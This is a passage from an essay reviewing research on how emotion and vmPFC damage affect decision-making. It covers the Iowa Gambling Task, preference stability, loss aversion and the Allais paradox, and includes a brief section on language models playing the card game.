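Maia and McClelland also objected to the idea that the patients ignore the future. In this game, a penalty arrives with the card that causes it, so each choice from deck B carries a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,250 immediately. Someone who cared only about the next card could therefore still play well by choosing the deck with the best average result per card.

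Patients with vmPFC damage may do poorly on the task because of the order of the cards. Deck B starts with nine $100 wins, so a player who stays with it is $900 ahead before the first penalty. To play well after that, the player has to give up a deck that used to be the best. This is a form of reversal learning, which many patients with vmPFC damage find difficult. In an early experiment by Rolls and others, patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes learned to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone. When the researchers swapped the rewards, the patients could say that the rule had changed but kept touching the old pattern.

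Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, tested this explanation by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer started out ahead, without changing the wins, penalties or long-run totals. Maia and McClelland report that patients with vmPFC damage did about as well as healthy people on this version.

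This is the most informative experiment on the game, because a patient who could not weigh long-run losses should have failed both versions. It suggests that these patients can learn which decks are good and choose accordingly, provided they don't first have to unlearn a liking for the bad ones. Their quick evaluation of deck B may be out of date rather than missing. An outdated evaluation would also explain how a patient could describe deck B as bad and still choose it.

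In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues said that giving up a rewarded choice requires an emotional "stop" signal, so their theory predicts a failure of reversal. They also pointed out that only some vmPFC patients have trouble with simple reversal tasks, and that the patients do leave a bad deck after a large loss but come back to it sooner than healthy people do. Other researchers fitted a mathematical model to the patients' choices, and the results suggested that the patients were basing their choices on the most recent outcome instead of the whole history.

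That last observation is a real problem for a simple version of the reversal explanation, since someone stuck on an old preference shouldn't leave at all. But we would expect a patient to come back soon if the loss frightened them briefly and they kept the old preference. The "stop" signal is a weaker reply. The brain must have some way of cancelling a preference, but nothing in these experiments shows that it goes through the body. The reversed game from 1994 is also inconclusive. If the good decks in that version looked bad at first, the patients again had a first impression to overcome.

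Both sides agree that people with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex also play badly. This area is important for working memory, so a low score can come from forgetting what the decks have done and is weak evidence about emotion by itself.

### What the skin response measures

The bad decks in the original game have larger wins and losses than the good decks, so players might sweat before choosing from them because more money is at stake. Tomb and others tested this in 2002 by giving the good decks the larger wins and losses. Players still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing from them. The Iowa group answered that somatic markers can be positive too, so the sweating might have signaled a good deck this time. Maia and McClelland object that players would then need some further bodily signal to know whether to approach or avoid a deck, and nobody had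 found one.

It is also unclear whether the skin response comes before the decision. In a simplified version of the game for rhesus monkeys, the response came after the animal had decided, while it was waiting for its reward. In people, it is hard to tell whether a response reflects choosing or waiting, because skin conductance changes slowly, over two or three seconds. Because players soon stop choosing from the bad decks, most of the recordings for those decks also come from early in the game, when it is still new to them.

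Some people learn the game without developing a stronger skin response before bad choices. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment by Crone and others, who divided 96 students into good, moderate and poor players. Only the good players had this response, though the moderate players had also learned to prefer the good decks. In a Japanese experiment with 40 students, skin responses before a choice were unrelated to how often people chose riskily, but people who reacted more strongly after seeing a card's result learned faster. This suggests that the skin response plays a larger role in learning from losses than in making each choice.

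One patient, with damage to the inner surface of the left frontal lobe, had the opposite combination. He played the game badly but had normal bodily and self-reported reactions to emotional pictures. His case is only suggestive, because reacting to pictures differs from anticipating a loss.

Xu and Huang report that a meta-analysis of healthy players found that anticipatory skin conductance was linked to success, but mostly weakly. The evidence was less clear for the difference between responses to good and bad decks, which matters more to Damasio's theory. Many studies had measured this difference but reported only the overall response, so Xu and Huang suspect that disappointing results went unpublished. In one large study, where about two-thirds of the players were experts in economics and finance, stronger responses went with worse scores.

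### Players with reduced bodily feedback

All this evidence is correlational. A more direct test is to see how people play when their brains receive less information from their bodies. According to Dunn and colleagues, the six patients with pure autonomic failure, which disables the nerves controlling sweating and heart rate, chose from the good decks more often than healthy players did. With so few patients, a normal score might have meant that the study was too small to detect a problem, but a better score is harder to dismiss in that way.

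The theory can more easily explain the normal scores that North and O'Carroll reported in 2001 for people with severed spinal cords. These people still get bodily signals by other routes, and over the years they might have come to rely more on the brain's simulation of bodily reactions. Testing people soon after the injury would help to rule out this adaptation.

Two results are weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Twenty people with peripheral neuropathy, a disease that reduces sensation from the body, played slightly worse than healthy people, but the researchers had published this only in conference abstracts. In another study, people with epilepsy played twice, once while an implant stimulated the vagus nerve and once without stimulation. They improved during the game with stimulation and got worse without it, but their overall scores did not differ between the two conditions.

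Bechara later proposed that people use the real body when outcomes are uncertain and the simulation when outcomes are predictable. This makes the patients' good scores harder to reconcile with the theory, because the card game is uncertain by design and losing bodily feedback should do the most harm there. Their success suggests that healthy people could manage the game with much less information from their bodies, though it doesn't show that they ignore that information when they play.

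### How healthy people play

Many healthy people don't learn to avoid decks A and B, although researchers compare patients with a norm in which they do. Bechara and Damasio themselves found that about 20% of healthy adults chose more often from the bad decks than from the good ones. Some of these people had normal anticipatory skin responses, and the researchers described them afterwards as risk-takers who had overridden the signal. Others had responses like the patients'. If a fifth of healthy adults fail the task but still manage their lives tolerably well, failing it can't be a very good measure of the problem that ruined Elliot's life.

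Xu and Huang describe a series of experiments by Chiu and others in which healthy players persistently preferred deck B, apparently because it rarely produces a loss. Nine of its ten cards are $100 wins. The usual score counts decks A and B together as "bad", so a healthy person who likes infrequent losses and a patient who cannot give up an old preference can get the same score.

Other findings make the score hard to interpret. In one study, women without a university education improved twice as much over the last 40 cards as women with one. Six studies of people with schizophrenia had conflicting results, ranging from no deficit to a deficit only in certain subtypes. People with many different psychiatric and neurological conditions do badly, so a low score can indicate a problem but is little help in identifying its cause.

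The game has strengths. People play much the same way for real money as for play money. In the Iowa group's larger sample, of 45 patients with frontal damage and 35 with damage further back, only those with damage in areas important to the theory seemed to play badly. Scores have also predicted some behaviour outside the laboratory, including sexual risk-taking among HIV-positive men who abused drugs. But what counts as good play depends on the payoffs. Pursuing large wins lowers a player's score in this game, whereas in an investment game that rewards risk-taking, patients with weakened emotional responses can do better than healthy people.

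### Language models play the game

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the game to five language models, which have no bodies, and to 120 people with an average age of about 19. They replaced the decks with treasure chests and changed the payoffs in case the models had read about the original. Each game lasted 80 rounds. Before each choice, the model received a written list of its earlier choices and their results. It had to give a reason with each answer.

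All five models scored higher than the people, by margins ranging from 1.1 standard deviations for GPT-4o to 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1. In the last ten rounds, people chose a good deck 62% of the time, GPT-4o 71%, and each of the other models more than 95%. These models are now old, so the result is better read as a minimum for what such systems can do.

The researchers then fitted a learning model to the choices, to see how the players might have arrived at them. It first converts each result *x* into a subjective value *u*:

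*u* = *x*^α for a gain, and *u* = −λ|*x*|^α for a loss

The number α sets how much the size of a result matters. When α is 1, a loss of $1,000 counts ten times as much as a loss of $100, and when α is close to 0 the two count almost the same. The number λ sets how much more losses count than gains. The model keeps a running value *E* for each deck:

new *E* = *A* × old *E* + *u*

It adds *u* only for the deck the player has just chosen. *A* is the share of the old value that remains after each round. The player then tends to choose the deck with the highest *E*, more or less consistently.

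| Player | Deck C, last ten rounds | Deck D, last ten rounds | *A* | α | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 29% | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 44% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 88% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 57% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| o4-mini | 80% | 15% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 39% | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.87 |

The people forgot much faster than the models. With *A* at 0.71, a result keeps only about 18% of its influence after five rounds, compared with about 89% for DeepSeek-R1. The equation used by Li and colleagues implies that the models weighed recent and past outcomes more evenly than people did, although they write the opposite. The models' better retention is not surprising, since they had the full record in front of them every time.

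The difference in α is larger still, and it may help explain why people like deck B. With the average human parameter values, the original game's payoffs and no forgetting, the formula gives ten cards from deck B a subjective value of about +29 and ten from deck D about +25. The rare large loss counts for so little that deck B looks slightly better, even though it loses money. With DeepSeek-R1's values, deck B comes to about −269 and deck D to about +80. This is only a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that a person whose evaluation works can still play badly if it gives too little weight to the size of a loss.

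Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly preferred deck D, which has rare penalties, and o4-mini strongly preferred deck C. The two decks pay the same on average, so choosing one over the other did not affect expected winnings. GPT-4o's preference for D persisted across 19 changes to the set-up, including different scores and instructions to role-play different kinds of people.

The models adapted less well in the other games. When betting on where a coin was hidden, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% of their points whether the odds were 6 to 4 or 9 to 1, while people bet more as the odds improved. In a card-sorting test with changing rules, four of the five models made more errors by sticking to an old rule than by guessing at random, although those four still scored higher than people overall.

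The card game results show that the task doesn't require a body, but people may still use theirs when they play, since two players can reach the same score in different ways. A person who has to remember 80 rounds may benefit from a gut feeling that a model with a written record does not need.

They also don't show that the game can be played without evaluation. Li and colleagues compared the models with two simple computer strategies that play very well. One, ε-greedy, keeps an average result for each deck, usually chooses the deck with the highest average, and occasionally tries another at random. It has no feelings and doesn't reason, but without its four averages it would have no basis for preferring any deck. A language model might keep similar estimates in its internal activity, or it might work out the answer afresh from the written record each round. To find out which, researchers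 would have to look inside the model and alter what they found.

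## Unstable preferences after damage to the valuation system

The card game requires people to learn what each deck is worth and then revise their opinion, so a low score may reflect poor learning as well as poor valuation. In a simpler test, the experimenter shows someone an apple and a pear and asks which they like better. There is nothing to learn and no right answer, so the experimenter can only check whether the person's choices are consistent.

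Researchers did not know whether the vmPFC mattered for all decisions or only for uncertain ones, such as those in the card game. To test this, Fellows and Farah (2007), in *The Role of Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Decision Making*, asked people with vmPFC damage to choose between pairs of foods, colours and famous people. If the area mattered only for uncertain decisions, the patients should have had no trouble saying whether they preferred red to green. But they contradicted themselves more often than people without this damage, and Fellows and Farah concluded that the area is needed even when nothing is uncertain.

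The contradictions were failures of transitivity. For example, someone might choose an apple over a pear and a pear over a plum, but then choose the plum over the apple. A person who really had such cyclical preferences would pay a little to swap a plum for a pear, again to swap the pear for an apple, and again to swap the apple for the plum, ending up with the same plum and less money.

Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, repeated the experiment with harder choices. They tested 15 patients with vmPFC damage, eight with frontal damage elsewhere and 23 healthy people. Each person saw every possible pair of 12 items once in each of five categories (colours, fruits, vegetables, landscapes and puppies), and chose one item from each pair. The researchers ranked the items by how often each person chose them,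 then counted an error whenever that person picked the lower-ranked item of a pair.

The vmPFC patients made more errors than either of the other groups. They were not significantly worse at judging which of two lines was longer or which of two men looked older, so they could compare things well enough when the question was factual.

The patients also chose about as quickly as healthy people and, like them, generally took longer when two items were close together in their own ranking. This is evidence against Damasio's suggestion that such patients see all their options as about equally good. If they did, their choices should have been unusually slow or unusually hasty, and a large gap in the ranking should not have made a choice much faster. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues think each option has a definite value for the patient at the moment of choosing, but that the value has changed by the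 next time the option appears. The patients' normal speed is also very unlike Elliot's hours of indecision over restaurants.

The instability may be separate from the difficulty with reversal learning that probably hurt patients in the card game. Eight of the 15 patients had also taken a reversal test. One of them did very poorly on the preference choices, with 59 errors in 330, but scored near the healthy average on reversal. The other seven showed only a weak trend towards doing badly on both.

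### A stricter test with snacks

Camille and others (2011) gave patients choices between real snacks in varying numbers and tested whether those choices fitted any stable set of values. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* explains the economic reasoning behind such tests, which give people a budget and then change the prices.

Suppose a shopper has $8 to spend on fruit. On Monday, oranges cost $2 and apples cost $1, and she buys three oranges and two apples. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two oranges and three apples. On each day, she could have bought the other day's basket for $7 and spent the remaining dollar on more fruit. If she always wants more fruit, her Monday purchase implies that she prefers Monday's basket, but her Tuesday purchase implies that she prefers Tuesday's, so no single ranking of the baskets can explain both.

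Henri-Bhargava and colleagues report that the patients with vmPFC damage made choices that were inconsistent with maximising value. They caution against counting their study and the snack experiment as independent evidence, because seven of their 15 patients took part in both.

### How noise alone makes cycles

These results could mean that the patients have truly cyclical preferences, or that they have an ordinary ranking but follow it less reliably. The difference matters because only in the second case could a consistent set of values describe what the patients are pursuing.

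Suppose someone's true order is A, then B, then C, and that they choose each pair in the true order with probability *p*, independently of the other pairs. Two patterns of choice form a cycle. In one, they get the first two pairs right and then choose C over A, which has probability *p*²(1 − *p*). In the other, they get the first two pairs wrong and then choose A over C, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)². Together these come to:

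chance of a cycle = *p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*(1 − *p*)

If a person has a perfectly transitive ranking and each choice between two options independently follows it with probability *p*, cycles appear in 9% of sets of three options at *p* = 0.9 and in 24% at *p* = 0.6. Tossing a coin for every choice would produce cycles in 25%.

A person with truly cyclical preferences favours A over B, B over C and C over A. If they follow each preference 90% of the time, a cycle appears in 73% of sets, which would be easy to spot. If they follow each only 60% of the time, a cycle appears in 28% of sets, close to the rate for the coin-tosser and for the person with a weak but transitive ranking. So counting cycles, as the early studies did, can't distinguish these three people when their choices are noisy.

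### Choices repeated fifteen times

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, avoided this problem by asking the same questions many times. They tested 13 people with vmPFC damage, 10 with frontal damage elsewhere and 20 healthy people. The items were artworks, brands of chocolate bar and monetary gambles. In each category, participants saw all ten possible pairs of five items and chose one item from each pair. They repeated each choice 15 times, usually over two sessions about a week apart. The researchers had picked artworks and chocolate bars that people like about equally, and all the gambles had the same average payout, so the choices were difficult.

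They then asked whether each person's choices could have come from a mixture of transitive rankings. In this model, a person may rank the items differently from one choice to the next, but every ranking is transitive. Suppose X beats Y 90% of the time and Y beats Z 90% of the time. At least 80% of the person's rankings must then contain both preferences, and in all of those X also beats Z. X must therefore beat Z at least 80% of the time. In general, where P<sub>xy</sub> is the probability of choosing X over Y:

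P<sub>xy</sub> + P<sub>yz</sub> − P<sub>xz</sub> ≤ 1

With five items, only 5% of all possible sets of choice percentages satisfy this rule for every trio.

| | vmPFC damage | Other frontal damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13 | 10 | 20 |
| Significant violations of the rule | 0 of 39 tests | 1 of 30 | 5 of 60 |
| Decision noise | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Cyclical choices | 9.9% | 9.1% | 5.7% |

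None of the patients with vmPFC damage significantly violated the rule in any category. All but one of the violations in the other groups involved gambles.

The noise figures come from a model of a single choice. In the model, support for one option or the other builds up over time, with a random jolt at each step, until it reaches a threshold and the person responds. The noise figure is the typical size of the jolts, and it was the only part of the model that differed between the groups. The patients' response times were also consistent with this. When they chose against their own usual ranking, they took 4.8 seconds on average, while healthy people doing the same took 6.4.

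The cyclical choices come from a separate set of ten or eleven items per category, in which each pair appeared once. As in the earlier experiments, a choice counted as cyclical if the person picked the item that their other choices ranked lower. The 9.9% is therefore a share of single choices and isn't comparable to the 9% in the example above, which is a share of sets of three.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the vmPFC keeps preferences stable but that people can choose rationally without it. The second claim is slightly too strong, because someone with weak preferences can easily pass the test. Someone who chooses by coin toss passes, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is less than 1. So does someone who favours A over B, B over C and C over A, as long as they make each of those choices no more than two-thirds of the time. The result rules out strong cyclical preferences, but passing doesn't by itself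 show that someone has any preferences.

The individual choices are better evidence that the patients were not choosing entirely at random. One of the patients with the most cyclical choices rejected the same artwork in 59 of 60 choices, but wavered among the other four, never favouring one over another more than 67% of the time. Someone choosing at random would almost never reject one artwork that often. Another patient's choices among the artworks were closer to random, never favouring one over another more than 73% of the time, but this patient chose one gamble over another 14 times out of 15.

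The evidence that the damage causes instability is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The differences between the vmPFC patients and healthy people in noise and in cyclical choices were both only just significant. After the researchers corrected for testing many individuals, only three of the 13 patients made significantly more cyclical choices than healthy people.

The patients with other frontal damage made nearly as many cyclical choices as the vmPFC patients, which is also a problem for the idea that stability depends especially on the vmPFC. Yu and colleagues suggest that the gambles may be responsible, since earlier studies had not included them and other frontal areas help people judge risk. If so, this group should have done worse with gambles in particular. The researchers found no sign that the differences between groups depended on the category, but with so few patients they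 could easily have missed such an effect. A better reason to treat the two groups differently is that the other frontal patients showed no extra noise on the repeated choices.

### What noise costs

An unstable preference does little harm if the options are nearly as good as each other. The average loss from a noisy choice is the chance of choosing wrongly multiplied by the difference in value:

average loss = chance of the wrong choice × difference in value

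Suppose one person compares two options with a random error whose standard deviation is $9, and for another person it is $12. The second person's comparisons are a third noisier. Yu and colleagues found the same proportional difference between the patients and healthy people, although they used a different model and did not measure noise in dollars.

| Difference in value | Wrong choices, $9 noise | Average loss | Wrong choices, $12 noise | Average loss |
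|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 41% | $0.82 | 43% | $0.87 |
| $10 | 13% | $1.33 | 20% | $2.02 |
| $30 | 0.04% | $0.01 | 0.6% | $0.19 |

With a difference of $2, both people are often wrong, but the extra noise costs only five cents per choice. With a difference of $30, mistakes are so rare that the extra noise costs less than 20 cents. The extra noise costs the most, about 70 cents, when the difference is in between, because mistakes are more common than at $30 and each one loses more than at $2.

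This makes noise a poor explanation for the worst decisions in Elliot's life. Putting all his savings into the building business was presumably far worse than leaving them in the bank, and modest noise should seldom reverse such a choice. Noise would be a better explanation if it grew with the stakes, so that someone who misjudged a chocolate bar by a few cents misjudged a house by thousands of dollars. We can't tell from the experiments with fruit and artworks whether it does.

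Small errors can also add up when someone gets many chances to change their mind. Suppose a dealer repeatedly offers to swap a customer's item, A or B, for the other one for a small fee, and the customer pays whenever the other item looks better at that moment. In the long run, a customer who favours A 90% of the time will accept 18% of these offers, while one who favours A 60% of the time will accept 48%. Both have transitive preferences, but the second loses money much faster.

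How inconsistent patients' choices are may depend on what they have to think about. In *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, people with vmPFC damage chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. The researchers counted an inconsistency whenever someone valued a delayed reward clearly more when the wait for it was longer. Under ordinary conditions, the patients averaged 0.75 inconsistencies and healthy people 0.94, which was not a significant difference. When the task also prompted them to imagine the future, the patients averaged 1.12 and healthy people 0.61. The prompt seems to have made the patients' choices less consistent than healthy people's, which casts doubt on the idea that more deliberation could make up for the damage.

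### Preferences without affect?

Messimeris and colleagues describe the inconsistencies in this whole group of studies as small, and add that the patients still make decisions readily. A healthy vmPFC is evidently not required for having preferences. Hume's view implies that an agent with no affect-like evaluation would have no preferences, so people who had lost all such evaluation should choose at random or not at all, but the patients do neither.

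But these patients are a poor test of Hume's view, because they keep much of their affect. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) list weaker bodily arousal in response to emotional material, poorer recognition of emotions and reduced empathy among the effects of the damage, but a person could have all of these problems and still enjoy chocolate. In addition, ten of the 15 patients in the study by Henri-Bhargava and colleagues had damage on only one side of the brain. Yu and colleagues suggest that other regions, such as the striatum, can support valuation when the vmPFC is damaged.

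The vmPFC might keep preferences stable without calculating value itself. Yu and colleagues point out that people can choose consistently by remembering what they chose last time, and that damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, also makes choices less consistent. They spaced out the repeated pairs to make earlier choices harder to remember, and Henri-Bhargava and colleagues found that patients with worse memories did not make more errors. Neither the spacing nor this finding rules out the possibility that the vmPFC stabilizes preferences by some means other than calculating value.

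In another experiment, reported in *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, people with vmPFC damage learned which actions earned which foods, then ate one of the foods until they had had enough of it. They rated that food's pleasantness much as healthy people did, but they kept choosing the action that earned it. They still had the affective response, but the damage seems to have weakened its effect on their actions.

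The worms in the study of bacterial foods chose as if maximising value, so consistent preferences don't require anything like a human emotional life. Such preferences may still require affect-like evaluation, which worms could well have.

Consistent choices also don't show whether someone's preferences have changed. In *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating*, patients with vmPFC damage rated artworks consistently and made choices that matched their ratings, which surprised the researchers. But their ratings were less similar to healthy people's than the ratings of patients with other frontal damage were, and their ratings varied most for the artworks that healthy people disliked. All the groups agreed closely about how bright the artworks were.

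## Decisions that improve after emotional responses are damaged

Damage that weakens emotional responses doesn't always make people choose worse. Damasio describes a patient with vmPFC damage who was driving on an icy road. Other drivers reached a patch of ice, braked in panic and skidded out of control. The patient remembered that braking was a mistake, pulled gently out of a skid and drove on.

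In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tested whether such patients could have a similar advantage with money. They designed a game in which fear of losing would cost the player money.

### The investment game

Each player started with $20 and played 20 rounds. In each round they could keep a dollar or invest it by handing it to the experimenter, who tossed a coin. On heads the player lost the dollar, and on tails they received $2.50. Investing was therefore worth $1.25 on average, compared with $1 for keeping the dollar. Someone who invested every time had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20. At the end, players received a gift certificate for whatever they had left.

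Many people dislike bets like this because of loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Suppose a loss counts twice as much as a gain. One round offers an even chance of gaining $1.50 or losing $1, so its subjective value is:

0.5 × 1.50 − 0.5 × 2 × 1 = −$0.25

The same person would value three rounds together at about +$0.19, because a win in one round can make up for a loss in another. Economists call it "myopic loss aversion" when people turn down bets one at a time that would be attractive as a bundle.

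The 15 patients had damage in areas important for emotion: the orbitofrontal cortex in eight, the insula or nearby somatosensory cortex in four, and the amygdala in three. Shiv and colleagues compared them with healthy people and with patients whose damage was in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

| | Emotion-related damage | Other brain damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15 | 7 | 19 |
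| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 60.7% | 57.6% |
| Invested after a win | 84.0% | 75.0% | 61.7% |
| Invested after a loss | 85.2% | 37.1% | 40.5% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $20.07 | $22.80 |

The final amounts exaggerate the patients' advantage. Each investment adds 25 cents on average, so someone who invests in every round should finish with about $25, and someone who invests in 57.6% of rounds with about $22.90. The patients' extra investments should have earned each of them about $1.30 more than a healthy person, and the rest of their $2.90 lead was luck in the coin tosses. Bad luck also explains why the patients with other brain damage finished behind the healthy group despite investing slightly more often.

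The reactions to losses are more informative. A loss made healthy people much less likely to invest in the next round, but it made no difference to the patients with emotion-related damage. Simple miscalculation does not fit the healthy players' choices well. If they had subtracted the dollar they staked from the $2.50 but forgotten that they would also keep a dollar by not investing, they would have valued a round at only 75 cents. Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara (2005) point out in *The dark side of emotion in decision-making* that someone who made this mistake should have avoided investing from the start. The median healthy player instead invested in 80% of the first five rounds and 40% of the last five.

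In *Taking gambles at face value*, Winkielman, Trujillo and colleagues (2022) showed healthy students a face before each round of a similar game. The students invested less often after an angry face than after a neutral or happy one, although the faces had nothing to do with the coin. This supports the idea that negative emotion makes people reluctant to invest.

People who do well in this game can still choose very badly elsewhere. In the second paper by Shiv and his colleagues, 32 people in treatment for drug or alcohol dependence invested in 80.9% of rounds and finished with $27.20 on average. Shiv warned, in a 2005 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, that people whose brain damage affects their emotions typically lose their jobs and friends.

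### Why the same patients lose at cards

All 15 patients had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game that rewards the opposite reaction to a loss. In the investment game, the player knows the odds and each toss is independent, so losing a dollar is no reason to stop. The next round is still worth $1.25. In the card game, the player has to discover which decks lose money, and a $1,250 penalty is the best available evidence against deck B.

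A simple learning rule shows how one trait could produce both results. After each round, the player updates an estimate of what an option is worth:

new estimate = old estimate + *r* × (result − old estimate)

The number *r* sets how far one result moves the estimate. Suppose two players use *r* = 0.1 after a win. After a loss, the first uses 0.1 and the second uses 0.02. In the card game, both start with an estimate of zero for deck B, win $100 nine times and then lose a net $1,150. In the investment game, both start with the correct estimate, a gain of 25 cents per round, and then lose three times in a row.

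| | Strong reaction to losses | Weak reaction to losses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for deck B | −$60 | +$37 |
| Estimate for investing | −$0.09 | +$0.18 |

The player with the strong reaction correctly turns against deck B but wrongly gives up investing. The player with the weak reaction does the reverse, continuing to invest but still liking deck B. These games suggest that a weak reaction to losses helps when a loss gives no information about what to do next, and hurts when it does.

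It is often hard to tell whether a loss will reverse or last. Bossaerts (2021), in *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making*, explains that extreme price movements are common in financial markets. Many reverse, so a trader can profit by treating them as noise, but others signal a lasting change. Bossaerts reports that the front part of the insula helps to tell the two apart. He also describes a study of 18 London traders, who were better than other people at sensing their own heartbeat. The traders who sensed it more accurately tended to make more money.

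That finding is only a correlation in a small group, but it fits poorly with Antoine Bechara's suggestion that successful investors might be "functional psychopaths". The investment game resembles a market where the odds are fixed and known to everyone.

The game also doesn't separate good judgement from boldness, because the boldest strategy was always the best one. If tails had paid $1.80, investing would have returned an average of only 90 cents, and a patient who still invested in 84% of rounds would have been reckless. Shiv and colleagues had predicted the patients' success partly because such patients take risks even when the losses are catastrophic.

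It is also uncertain whether the patients have one fixed trait. In the card game, a mathematical model suggested that patients with vmPFC damage relied too much on the latest outcome, but in the investment game the latest outcome hardly affected them. Perhaps a lost dollar was too small to matter, or knowing the odds helped them ignore it. Under the learning rule, a weak reaction to losses could explain both results, but nobody has shown that it does.

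### Patient MJ

*Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) describes the most striking case of improvement, a 59-year-old man known as MJ who had damage to the vmPFC on both sides. Twenty-nine years earlier, someone had attacked him from behind and he had fallen onto railings. He spent two weeks in a coma but recovered well enough to return to work and keep his job.

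However, his personality had changed. He sometimes hugged strangers, showed little empathy and could lose his temper for up to an hour over very little. He also struggled to weigh options, and could take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu. Unlike the patients from Iowa, he scored normally on the card game.

Manohar and colleagues gave him a different game. In each of 160 rounds, he chose red or blue and then bet £1, £2, £5, £10 or £20 that his colour would win. Each colour had a 70% or 30% chance of winning, and these chances changed without warning every 8 or 16 rounds. They changed independently, so sometimes both colours were likely to win or both were likely to lose.

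If a colour wins with probability *p*, the average result of betting *b* pounds on it is:

average result = *b* × (2*p* − 1)

A £20 bet on a good colour therefore gains £8 on average, and the same bet on a bad colour loses £8. When both colours are bad, the player should bet £1, which loses only 40p on average. A player who chooses colours well can still do badly by betting the wrong amounts.

MJ won £114, more than anyone else in the experiment. The 33 healthy people won £13.97 on average, and 16 patients with damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex won £8.24. MJ picked the right colour in 57% of rounds, not significantly more often than healthy people, who did so in 52%. He also didn't bet significantly more than the other patients. He won more because he placed his large bets when he was likely to win.

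To see what drove the bets, the researchers used each player's earlier results to estimate how good each colour should have seemed to them. Only the chosen colour's chance of winning should affect the bet. But healthy people also tended to repeat the size of their last bet, and they bet less when the other colour seemed good. They apparently confused how likely they were to have chosen the better colour with how likely it was to win. If both colours have a 70% chance of winning, a player may have no idea which is better but should still bet £20 on either.

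MJ's bets depended less on his previous bet than healthy people's did, and more on how good his chosen colour was. The other colour's value influenced him as much as it did them. The patients with one-sided damage had lost more of the biases than MJ, since the other colour no longer affected their bets and the previous bet had less effect. Yet they earned no more than healthy people, so losing a bias evidently isn't enough to make someone bet well. Their bets were larger overall but did not follow the chosen colour's value significantly more closely.

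MJ's success is also poor evidence that ignoring outcomes helps. The chances kept changing, so wins and losses were informative, and he used them more than any other player did. He raised his bets more than the others when he stayed with a colour that had just won. He does seem to have ignored his old bets.

His winnings are weaker evidence than they look, because luck on three bets could account for his £100 lead over the average healthy player. Winning three £20 bets instead of losing them makes a difference of £120. His pattern of betting is better evidence, but he is still one man out of 50. Manohar and colleagues add that an injury like his can cause microscopic damage well beyond the area visible on a scan, and that he had decades to adapt to it.

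Other patients with vmPFC damage have not shown the same skill. *Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Patients with Posterior Parietal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Injury* (Studer, Manes and colleagues, 2013) reports that 13 such patients did worse than healthy volunteers in a roulette game. MJ's trouble with menus suggests that his skill may be limited to choices with a clear score, where he doesn't have to work out what he wants.

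### Losing the fear of loss

Damage to the amygdala may have a more selective effect on choice. *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion* (2010) describes two people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain who considered a range of gambles. According to Caltech, where some of the researchers worked, one gamble was an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15. Anyone who weighs losses more than a third more heavily than gains will refuse this bet, as most people do. The two patients accepted such bets much more often than similar people without the damage.

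The two people responded normally when a gamble's average payoff or risk changed, so they were not simply reckless. The investment game did not provide this evidence, though here it comes from only two people.

People who are less afraid of loss don't always earn more. In *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test*, two patients born with amygdala damage played a computer game in which they collected tokens while a predator might wake up. They spent less time in the safe place than healthy people and collected more tokens, but they finished with no more than the healthy people did, presumably because they also lost more.

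### The Allais paradox

Other patients have seemed more rational in the sense that their choices were more consistent. The standard example is a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In it, you draw one of 100 numbered tickets. You first choose between lotteries A and B, and then between C and D.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €500,000 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
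| B | €500,000 | nothing | €2,500,000 |
| C | nothing | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| D | nothing | nothing | €2,500,000 |

Most people choose A, whose payoff is certain, and then D. But tickets 1 to 89 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they give no reason to prefer either lottery in a pair. On the remaining 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Someone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. This argument relies on the independence axiom, which is central to the standard theory of rational choice.

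Bertoux, Cova and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox*, tested 14 people with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia, which changes personality and typically damages the vmPFC, along with 13 people with Alzheimer's disease and 12 healthy people. One question offered $10,000 for certain or a 90% chance of $15,000. A second question divided both chances by ten, offering a 10% chance of $10,000 or a 9% chance of $15,000. The healthy people and those with Alzheimer's disease tended to change their preference when neither option was certain, but the people with frontotemporal dementia were much less likely to do so.

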